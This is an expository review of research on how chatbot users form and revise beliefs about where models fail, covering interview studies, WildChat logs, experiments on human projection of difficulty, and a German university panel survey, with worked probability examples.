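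Slow feedback is also often ambiguous. If good advice raises the chance that a job application leads to an interview from 20% to 25%, a rejection is only 1.07 times as likely after bad advice as after good advice. An applicant who thought the advice had a 50% chance of being bad should raise that estimate to just 52% after a rejection. By contrast, if 70% of faulty programs crash and only 2% of sound ones do, a crash raises a 20% probability of a fault to 90%.

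Without clear feedback, people look for substitutes, such as whether different results agree. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people checking claims in data-driven articles with AI and manual tools. Twelve of them trusted results more when the results agreed and less when they conflicted. Agreement is useful evidence if the sources make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of each other, the answers they agree on are wrong only about 1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. Asking the same chatbot again is often closer to the second case.

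Learning about errors may also lower people's opinion of a system without making that opinion more accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three experiments in which people gave a system feedback on its output. When the task had objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response. People who correct a system may remember its errors and overlook any improvement.

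When someone uses one chatbot for many purposes, uneven feedback can make it seem more reliable at the tasks where it is less reliable. Suppose a user asks 50 programming questions and 50 history questions, and the model gets 5 of the programming questions and 15 of the history questions wrong. If the user discovers 80% of the programming errors but only 10% of the history errors, they will notice four errors in programming and one or two in history. They will probably conclude that the model is better at history, although it makes three times as many mistakes there.

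## What frequent users believe about where models fail

Regular chatbot users tend to describe a model's reliability in rules and comparisons rather than percentages. They say that it looks things up like Google, that it is fine for summaries but not for citations, or that it gets things right if you ask properly. These folk theories matter for calibration because users rely on them to decide which answers to check.

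| Kind of belief | Example | How an error can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| How the model gets its answers | It searches the web and summarises what it finds | It answered without searching |
| Which tasks are safe | It is good at summaries | The user doesn't compare the summary with the original |
| Which signs betray an error | Wrong answers sound strange | The wrong answer sounds normal |
| Which prompts prevent an error | Asking for reliable sources produces them | The model invents the sources too |

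The evidence comes from interviews, open-ended surveys, observation and chat logs. It shows what people believe and how they check models' answers, but it doesn't measure calibration.

### How the model gets its answers

Some regular users picture a chatbot as a search engine. O'Brien interviewed 14 scientists who program with language models and asked how their tool worked. Three compared ChatGPT with Google, and one of them said it "uses a ranking algorithm just like Google" and then summarises the results. Others said it had a database or had memorised things online. One thought it did calculations like Wolfram Alpha, a website that solves mathematical problems, and another thought it could run code by itself.

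Someone who thinks ChatGPT consults a programming library's official documentation has little reason to read it themselves. One interviewee no longer read documentation, explaining, "I can ask ChatGPT to read them".

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found a similar belief in an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About four in five used language models at least weekly. One respondent did not verify answers because they supposedly came "from valid Google sources".

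O'Brien also led a larger study of such expectations, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), based on 11,429 WildChat conversations involving Python code. The free chatbot in these conversations could not open web pages, run code or make images. Language models flagged possible misunderstandings, and a researcher then read every flagged conversation. In 450 conversations, about 4% of the total, users asked for something that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked.

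| What the request presupposed | Conversations | Users who did this in two or more conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 18% |
| Working like a calculator | 85 | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 10% |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 0% |

When people asked for an image, the chatbot typically replied that it couldn't make one, and none of them asked again in another conversation. Requests to read web pages failed less visibly. The chatbot explicitly said it lacked some ability in only about a quarter of those conversations, and sometimes it wrote as though it had read the page. One reply listed "key points" from a linked page but described a different method from the one on the page. People who repeatedly asked it to read web pages accounted for nearly half of the conversations with such requests.

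People may keep beliefs that nothing visibly contradicts, which would explain this contrast. But the contrast could also arise because people whose requests visibly failed stopped using the chatbot, and the researchers could identify users only by IP address.

A request also doesn't prove that the user believed the chatbot could fulfill it. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and about 18% of the 450 conversations may have contained pasted coursework, so an instruction to run code could have come from a teacher. OpenAI also added a Python interpreter to GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default, so the same expectation could be wrong for one user and right for another. Users who had correctly learned that ChatGPT couldn't run code soon had to unlearn it.

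Other users have a more accurate picture than those who think of the model as a database. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers at an American university, 35 of whom actively used language models. One described the model as a "mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities" and concluded that it could not be trusted. That description doesn't help much in deciding which answers to check, because it applies equally to right and wrong ones.

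### Which tasks are safe

Users also limit which tasks they give a chatbot. Of the 36 people Viana and colleagues interviewed, 35 had set such limits. One used the model for routine plots, while another had stopped using it to find research papers because it kept inventing them.

Some participants set such limits to protect private information, and others to keep their own skills, so the limits don't always reflect beliefs about accuracy. A student who refuses to draft essays with ChatGPT may have no opinion about how often its essays are wrong.

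Many people mix up how often a model is wrong with how much an error would matter. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they decided whether to check an answer based on the possible consequences of an error. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

This makes little sense as an estimate of accuracy, because an answer doesn't become more likely to be right when less depends on it. The respondent may have been describing their willingness to rely on an answer, which can reasonably vary with the stakes, or they may ask harder questions when accuracy matters.

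Many users consider summarising a safe task for chatbots. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour on research tasks they had already planned, then interviewed them. The four who were summarising papers checked parts of the summary when they already knew the paper. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, partly because they thought chatbots were good at summarising, even though they were least able to notice mistakes in those summaries without checking.

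One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents, having "had a lot of texts summarized" by ChatGPT, was alarmed by the survey's example of a false answer. Until then, the respondent had apparently given little thought to whether the summaries were right.

Some of the scientists in O'Brien's study had more specific beliefs about accuracy. Four thought error rates differed between programming languages or libraries. Another thought ChatGPT usually handled data structures well but occasionally made up a function. These beliefs come closest to calibration by type of task.

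### Which signs betray an error

About two-thirds of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they had come across hallucinations, meaning false but plausible output. Of these, 58% said they had recognized the errors by the poor content. A few relied on intuition or common sense, and one checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed more specific warning signs. Researchers became suspicious when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, when a bold claim had no reference, or when the chatbot had merged two items in a list. References in academic format reassured one researcher but made another wary, because ChatGPT had produced "phantom references" before.

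In O'Brien's interviews, one scientist judged generated code by "a feeling of recognition", because good code looked like something they would have written. Another accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it".

Beliefs about the warning signs of a wrong answer are hard to disprove. Suppose that four of a model's ten wrong answers look strange, and a user checks only strange-looking answers. The user can find at most those four errors, so the belief that wrong answers look strange will always seem correct. The six errors that contradict it go unchecked. About 14% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents were unsure whether they had encountered hallucinations, and one pointed out that not noticing any didn't rule them out.

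Users also need to know the subject to recognize some signs of error. In one WildChat conversation, the chatbot calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and the user moved on to the next problem. The conventional answer is around 255 kelvin.

### Which prompts prevent an error

Users often believe they can avoid errors by writing better prompts. Of Viana and colleagues' 36 participants, 32 reworded prompts to get a better answer, eight told the model to adopt a role, and five broke tasks into pieces. One participant asked for a recipe using only the ingredients at home, and the model suggested other ingredients three times in a row. The participant learned to write more specific prompts and eventually "got the hang of it".

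Rewording a request makes sense when the model has misunderstood it, but may not help when the model lacks the information. One academic observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues asked three times for sources in a new research area and received invented references in proper academic format. Others started new chats to try to prevent confusion.

Five of O'Brien's 14 interviewees said the length or complexity of a prompt affected whether the answer was correct. Others put many steps into one prompt, which one of them found much more efficient.

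Sometimes a serious failure changed how people wrote prompts. One scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of code that controlled data collection from cameras and asked it to add a feature. The new version left out the instructions that switched the cameras on, so they collected no data overnight. The scientist then stopped pasting in all the code at once. ChatGPT had apparently removed lines unexpectedly in earlier conversations too, but the scientist had kept pasting in all the code.

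### When people don't do what they say

People don't always check chatbots' answers the way they say they do. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, but some of them also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically.

O'Brien found a similar mismatch by comparing interviews with chat logs. One scientist tried to teach new lab members to sense when ChatGPT was wrong, but had accepted a program of about 40 lines that smoothed data over twice the intended time window and failed to remove duplicate events. The scientist noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

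Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied 16 researchers, nine of whom said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. Researchers can use a model without trusting it if they check its answers, but six postponed checking until they needed the information for their own work. This can save effort, since much of what a researcher reads never ends up in a paper, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. The sessions were too short to show whether it did.

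Six participants noticed inaccuracies but accepted them. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter for the task. Another was more clearly inconsistent. This researcher distrusted ConsensusGPT, a chatbot for finding papers, but rejected a paper because Consensus, the service behind the chatbot, had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

These cases suggest that surveys overstate how often people check. They don't show by how much, because the researchers picked examples and did not systematically compare what each person said with what they did.

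### How beliefs survive contrary evidence

An error doesn't necessarily change a user's opinion of a model. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust may be reasonable in people who already expected some errors.

Viana and colleagues describe continued use as a cycle. A failure alerts the user to a risk, and they respond by checking more, rewording prompts or avoiding certain tasks. They then find a reason to accept the remaining risk, until another failure restarts the cycle. A person can go through this many times and still believe the model is generally reliable, because each failure seems to require only a small adjustment.

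One such adjustment is to blame the prompt. In Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study, a researcher wanted papers on storytelling but got a list on something else. The researcher reread the conversation, briefly suspected that writing "narratives" in the first prompt had caused the problem, and only then realised that the chatbot had never suggested suitable papers. But O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts blamed the model instead.

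A chatbot's reply can also lead users to blame something other than the model for an error. One WildChat user asked for a program to analyse weather data on a website that the chatbot couldn't open. The chatbot wrote code with invented column names, and the program crashed. When the user reported the error message, the chatbot recommended checking that the data had loaded correctly, which was misleading about the cause.

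Other users distrust models only for certain tasks. In Viana and colleagues' study, 22 participants had stopped using models for some tasks but still used them for others. If models really are worse at those tasks, these users may have learned accurately. But treating each new weakness as an exception can also let users keep believing that models are generally reliable.

Some people excuse a model's mistakes as they would a person's. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said that ChatGPT "can make mistakes like a human". In Viana and colleagues' study, 20 of the 36 participants switched between treating the model as a tool and as something like a person. The student who called it a mathematical framework also thanked it and felt obliged to be polite. Viana and colleagues suggest that seeing a model as human-like makes its failures easier to forgive, but they did not count how many participants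 forgave it for that reason.

People may also keep using a model without believing it is reliable. Among the same 36 participants, 29 said it saved time or effort, and 17 cited their institutions' demands. Their continued use therefore doesn't show that they are poorly calibrated.

Failures do sometimes lead to a larger change. One doctoral student in Viana and colleagues' study had depended on ChatGPT for statistical programming. After two fruitless hours of prompting, the student learned the operation they needed from documentation and videos in 30 minutes. Soon afterwards, the student found that a graph never changed because the generated code produced the data they wanted to see instead of using the real data. The student then began turning to documentation first and to ChatGPT only as a last resort. Like the others in the study, this account comes from a single interview, so it relies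 on the student's memory of how their beliefs changed.

### Experience and technical training

Experience with chatbots and technical knowledge may affect beliefs differently, but researchers have rarely separated the two. *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025) examined how people understood ChatGPT's nonsensical replies. According to a summary in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people with a computer-science background or extensive experience with language models treated such replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the machine was acting on its own, which disturbed them and contributed to a general fear of AI.

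This comparison groups technical training and heavy use together, so it doesn't show which one matters. If heavy users more often have technical training, heavy use will seem to make a difference even if only the training does. A fair test would compare heavy users with light users among people who have technical training, and again among people who don't.

Programming experience doesn't seem to be enough to give people an accurate picture of how chatbots work. The three scientists who compared ChatGPT with Google had three, six and eight years of programming experience. Expertise in language models is more relevant, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues also noticed misconceptions among people who had it, which suggests that it doesn't remove them all.

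Experience with chatbots may teach people which tasks to avoid, since participants in Viana and colleagues' study remembered changing their habits after failures. But a mistaken expectation can survive repeated use, as it did for the WildChat users who kept asking a chatbot to read web pages. Ryser and colleagues recorded how often people used language models but did not compare the beliefs of frequent and occasional users.

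Recognising nonsense is also different from knowing where plausible errors are likely. One of O'Brien's interviewees, an engineering academic with 50 years' experience, said that after working with people for a long time, you know what they can and can't do. He didn't yet have that sense of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, because its performance was "really variable".

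## How well users' beliefs predict the models' errors

A user who thinks a chatbot is good at maths but bad at citations has made a prediction that researchers can test. They ask people how likely the model is to answer each of a set of questions correctly, then compare the estimates with the model's results. People make their estimates without seeing the model's answers, so the test measures whether they can predict its errors rather than whether they can spot them.

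Suppose a user gives the model a 90% chance of being right on each of ten maths problems and a 40% chance on each of ten citations. The model gets six maths problems and eight citations right. The user's overconfidence about maths and underconfidence about citations nearly cancel out, leaving a calibration gap of −5 points. But the user's AUC is about 0.38, which is worse than guessing. If they checked only the citations, which they trust less, they would miss four of the six errors.

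Most tests of this kind used models that companies have since replaced. The models' scores are out of date, but the experiments still show how people form expectations.

### Expecting one general ability

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants guessed their own score and that of another player, either a person or an AI. The researchers had matched the AI and human players' accuracy on each topic, so participants had no reason to rate them differently except their own expectations.

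Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, but another person to beat them by only 0.8. The other two-thirds saw the real scores after each set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also expected that if the AI did well on one topic, it would do well on the others. They expected this much more of the AI than of a person, although the real scores showed no such difference. When the AI did poorly overall, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts. On average, they had already been underestimating its scores in maths and video games, so the feedback made their beliefs about those topics less accurate.

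Participants learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but their estimates for the four topics were still too close together after 16 sets, even with feedback on every set. Generalising a little between topics is sensible when each has come up in only a few sets, since a single score may be lucky. The study measured calibration by kind of task directly, though over one session.

### Generalising from one answer to another

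In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) examined what people conclude about a model from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

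For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This is consistent with Kelly and colleagues' result, because one answer about a television comedy is much weaker evidence than a score on 12 questions. To study the cases where people did generalise, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when and how people would do so. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

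They then scored the predicted beliefs against the answers of eight real models:

> score = belief that the answer is right, if it is right
>
> score = α × belief that the answer is wrong, if it is wrong

The weight α reflects how serious errors are. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. With α = 99, the score suits a user who relies on the model only when at least 99% confident that it is right. The researchers rescaled the average scores to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

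| Model | User requires 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when errors carried a small penalty and the worst when they were penalized most heavily, at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the eight scores at that level differ by only 0.013, and they rest on BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The scores are all low, which is more striking than the differences between them. Almost all the weight at the 99% level falls on wrong answers, so GPT-4's score of 0.38 means that people would give its wrong answers a little under a 40% chance of being wrong. They would do hardly any better with the other models.

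Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model can lead to worse results. One model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users soon learn to ask the first model only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. They assume that the second can do all of maths. If they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets a third of them wrong.

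### Judging AI by what people find hard

Users of the second model go wrong because they assume that anyone who can do hard maths can do easier maths. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this habit human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They express it as a weighted average:

> perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for AI

A user with λ = 0 knows exactly which tasks are hard for the AI, and a user with λ = 1 assumes they are the same tasks that are hard for people.

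The test for projection used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school assessment. A problem's difficulty was the share of people who got it wrong. People got 67% right on average. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

Another 911 people tried some of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, with a small payment for accuracy. Their average estimate was 80%, so overall they were almost perfectly calibrated. But they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when it had solved roughly 80% of each.

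Participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for a different, hard one. A success raised their estimate more when people found the solved problem difficult, and a failure lowered it more when people found the failed problem easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's regressions imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was about 5 points.

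Here is how one easy mistake can put a user off a model that is good at hard tasks. Suppose the user thinks that the model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects these success rates:

| | Tasks that people find easy | Tasks that people find hard |
|---|---|---|
| If the model is strong | 95% | 60% |
| If the model is weak | 60% | 10% |

The user therefore expects the model to succeed on 35% of hard tasks. A human colleague succeeds on 23%, so the user gives the hard tasks to the model. Then the model gets an easy question wrong. A weak model would do that 40% of the time and a strong one 5%, so the user now thinks there is an 11% chance that the model is strong. They now expect it to succeed on 16% of hard tasks, so they give those tasks to the colleague.

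The model succeeds on 66% of tasks, whether people find them easy or hard. A user who stops using it after it gets an easy question wrong has 23 successes over 100 hard tasks instead of 66. If the mistake had been on a hard question, the user's estimate would have fallen only to 25%, and they would have kept using the model. But because the model's error rate doesn't depend on difficulty, the two mistakes are equally good evidence of how often it fails.

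The 66% and 23% come from another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people solved 78% of the easy tasks. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a task to a person or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more easy tasks and ten more hard ones. The best plan, giving the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI, yields 14.4 successes out of 20 on average. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1.

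When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants chose the best plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave it everything. Projection causes the opposite mistake here from the one in the example. Because the AI succeeds on hard tasks, it seems certain to beat people on easy ones.

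The researchers had picked the success rates to make that mistake likely, and it lost participants only about one success in 20. The mistake was also harder to avoid because people beat the AI by only 12 points on easy tasks, while the AI beat them by 43 on hard ones. Most participants still found the best plan, which suggests that clear feedback can overcome projection.

Projection also affects how people react to other kinds of mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions, had given a useless answer. Some answers were mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. The stranger answers reduced trust by 75% more, and 39% of the parents who saw them later chose a link to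 Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so some of these parents probably avoided a tool that would have helped them.

### An experiment that did not find the expected effect

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (April 2026), tested whether mistakes on easy tasks also make people use a tool less. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool turning ten written requests into diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

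Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if they succeeded. The researchers had preregistered five predictions, and three failed.

| Preregistered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | Supported: average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | Failed: 23 cents against 25, not a significant difference |
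| That difference grows when there are several errors | Failed: it was slightly smaller |
| Three easy errors lower bids at least as much as five hard ones, within 5 cents | Supported |
| One easy error lowers bids at least as much as three hard ones, within 5 cents | Failed narrowly |

The prediction about three easy errors was supported, but this is weak evidence that difficulty matters. Average bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, so a 5-cent margin is generous.

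Bids measure reliance, but they translate poorly into beliefs. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would bid 27 cents if they thought the chance of success was 54%, and 21 cents if they thought it was 42%. Yet participants who saw one error had seen the tool succeed 90% of the time, and those who saw five had seen it succeed 50% of the time. Participants may have learned too little from what they saw, but they may also have disliked risk or doubted their ability to write the request, which they now had to do themselves.

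This result doesn't show that people have stopped projecting human difficulty onto AI. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy tasks lowered participants' ratings slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. The errors also followed an obvious pattern, which participants may have learned. Someone who had seen the tool fail only on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less on simple ones and more on complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged.

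Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care whether they can predict a tool's failures and whether those failures resemble a person's. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. To test their suggestion, the researchers propose comparing obvious error patterns with ones that are hard to notice.

### Looking for faults and trusting the chatbot more

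People can also test their beliefs about a chatbot by trying to make it fail. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic or unfair answers from a chatbot. They held 551 conversations with it, mostly about topics from their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they expected. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found problems.

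The study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the new ratings were more accurate. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated the session as a personal audit and took finding no faults as proof of reliability. Finding no faults is some evidence of reliability, but its strength depends on how likely the user's questions were to expose one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased on some subject, and their questions would expose the bias one time in five. Finding nothing should lower their estimate only to 44%. An expert who started with the same estimate, but whose questions would expose the bias nine times in ten, could lower it to 9%.

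This can't be the whole explanation, because trust also rose among people who did find problems. Tolsdorf and colleagues point to how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed. The University of Maryland adds the chatbot's professional tone, fast replies and citations. Participants who had trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report problems. They may have searched less carefully or been more forgiving, and either would help preserve their original opinion.

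### Teaching people where a model fails

If people don't discover a model's weaknesses by themselves, someone could teach them about those weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, but the lessons did not make people more accurate at answering questions with GPT-3.5's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

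They first asked whether the model had failure patterns worth teaching, meaning kinds of question on which it often goes wrong. They used two measures:

> coverage = the model's errors on this kind of question ÷ all its errors
>
> error ratio = wrong answers on this kind of question ÷ right answers on this kind of question

A pattern with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and one with a low error ratio would make people avoid the model on questions it usually gets right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. By that standard, there were patterns to teach in GPT-3.5's answers to a widely used set of exam questions. The model reached the minimum in every maths subject and in two health subjects, which together accounted for 37% of its health errors.

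Finding patterns in a model's errors automatically was harder. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often came fairly close to the known patterns, scoring up to about 4.5 out of 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 3.25 at best, so their participants may have learned from inaccurate descriptions.

Stringham and colleagues then used the same descriptions to teach 20 people. Before and after the lesson, each participant said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the AI would fail. The researchers did not measure whether they would also have answered more questions correctly.

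People can learn to anticipate a model's errors without getting more answers right, because knowing that the model will fail doesn't supply the correct answer. Suppose a model is right on 12 of 20 questions with four options each. A user who always relies on it is right to do so on 12 questions and gets 12 answers right. After a lesson, the user avoids the model on six of the eight questions it would get wrong, but also on two it would get right. They now decide correctly whether to rely on it on 16 questions. But if they have to guess on the eight questions they answer without the model, they get two right on average, which still makes 12 correct answers when added to the ten they get with its help.

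The study is encouraging but small. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and they saw the same 20 questions twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. The exact percentages mean little with so few questions per subject, but even accurate descriptions would do harm if people applied them too widely.

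### Whether frequent users predict errors better

These experiments compare people in several ways, but none of the comparisons below is between frequent and infrequent chatbot users.

| Study | How it compares participants |
|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | With and without feedback; judging an AI or a person |
| Vafa and colleagues | All participants together |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Main results combine all participants, with familiarity with AI as a control |
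| Anthis and colleagues | Heavy, moderate and light consumers of content about AI |
| Tolsdorf and colleagues | Higher and lower trust at the start |
| Stringham and colleagues | With and without graduate training in computer science |

The closest evidence comes from Anthis and colleagues, who asked people how often they read or watched anything about AI, from films to research papers. Among those who had seen five errors on easy tasks, people who rarely or never did bid about 9 cents less than heavy consumers. They were also the only group to bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Familiarity may therefore weaken projection. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and someone can read about AI every day without using it.

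In the teaching study, participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it improved by 11. This may mean newcomers have more to learn, but the groups differed in technical training rather than practice, and the sample was 20 people.

Users can also know about AI without knowing where it fails. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who knew more AI terms did better on wrong answers, but they measured literacy by asking how familiar people were with seven terms, including "transformer" and "retrieval-augmented generation". A user could know all seven and still not know which maths problems a model gets wrong.

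An opinion piece published by WBUR (2026), a public radio station in Boston, argues that people who use AI are losing the ability to assess what they know, and expresses particular concern about technologically literate users. Self-assessment is separate from calibration towards the model, and people can be good at one and poor at the other. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, feedback changed people's estimates of the other player's score but did little to correct their estimates of their own.

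### When correct beliefs go out of date

Even a user who has learned where a model fails may have to relearn this when the company replaces it. Stringham and colleagues tested several models on 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each one required. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five kinds of problem, while GPT-4o did on only one. Someone who had learned to avoid all five kinds with GPT-3.5 would have been too pessimistic about at least four of them after switching to GPT-4o.

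The researchers compared only models, so their results don't show how long users hold on to outdated rules. Users who have stopped giving the model a kind of task, like the lawyer who no longer asks for citations, are likely to be slow to update their rules. Projection could make the delay longer. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model of improving technology, people who project human difficulty onto AI adopt it later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that people do better.

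As models improve and their errors become rarer and more scattered, even correct simple rules about which tasks to avoid may also help users less. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5's five failure patterns covered 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o's single pattern covered 11%.

Users can quickly retest an old rule about where a model fails if the model has changed a lot. Suppose a model used to get 40% of a certain kind of problem wrong and its replacement gets 5% wrong. A user tries ten such problems with known answers and drops the rule if the new model makes no more than one mistake. The user will drop the rule 91% of the time if the model has improved that much, and only 5% of the time if it hasn't improved at all.

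## Students followed over weeks and months

University courses are a convenient place to follow chatbot users because students come back every week, do similar tasks and get their work graded. Most studies of students record how often they use a chatbot, and some include questions about whether they trust it or check its answers. Only one study comes close to comparing belief with accuracy on several dates.

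### Six months at a German university

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, run in three waves over about six months with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and by the third wave all participants used ChatGPT.

Each wave contained the same four maths problems. Participants had to find 20% of 150, identify a right-angled triangle, calculate the probability of two successive draws, and maximise a profit under constraints. Those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

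The drop in accuracy from 95.2% to 47.8% reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the easiest and hardest problems in the third wave, not a decline over time. On the hardest problem, accuracy hardly changed across the three waves (50.0%, 46.7% and 47.8%). The abstract also includes a second-wave result, that belief exceeded performance by 34.6 points on the most complex problems.

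Hümmer and colleagues subtract the share of correct answers from the share of people who thought their solution was correct. This gap can be compared across waves, unlike the headline figures.

| Problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | +3.9 points | −3.2 | +12.8 |
| Probability | +27.9 | +23.9 | +21.5 |
| Profit | +13.6 | +34.6 | +46.0 |

On the profit problem, people became much more confident without becoming more accurate, as we would expect if use erodes calibration. On the probability problem, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed slightly. That gap was already large in the first wave, so the six months of use that followed can't have created it.

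The team's separate reports on each wave mostly agree with these figures. The first also found that people overestimated their accuracy on complex problems, and the second gives the same 34.6 points. The third, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), instead puts the largest gap at 80.8 points. The later paper repeats that number in one table, but its count of 11 correct answers out of 23 gives a gap of 46 points.

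### Why the gap may not have grown

Hümmer and colleagues ran no inferential tests. On the profit problem, the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 63.6% (7 of 11 people) in the first wave to 93.8% (15 of 16) in the third. If the two groups contain different people, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the rise could easily be chance.

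The two figures behind the gap also come from different groups within a wave. In the third wave, 16 people gave their opinion of the solution to the profit problem, but the accuracy figure covers all 23 participants. If those 16 gave all 11 correct answers, 69% of them were right and their gap was 25 points. If they gave only four, the fewest possible, their gap was 69 points. The possible range is even wider for the first wave, so we can't tell from the published totals whether the gap grew.

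Even a perfectly calibrated group could show a large gap on this measure. Suppose everyone thinks their solution has a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of the solutions are right. If they are asked whether their solution is correct and they all answer "yes", the gap is 40 points, although nobody is overconfident. Asking for a probability would have avoided this.

Some people also left the study and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. So although the researchers call it a panel, its results have to be read more like those of a repeated cross-section.

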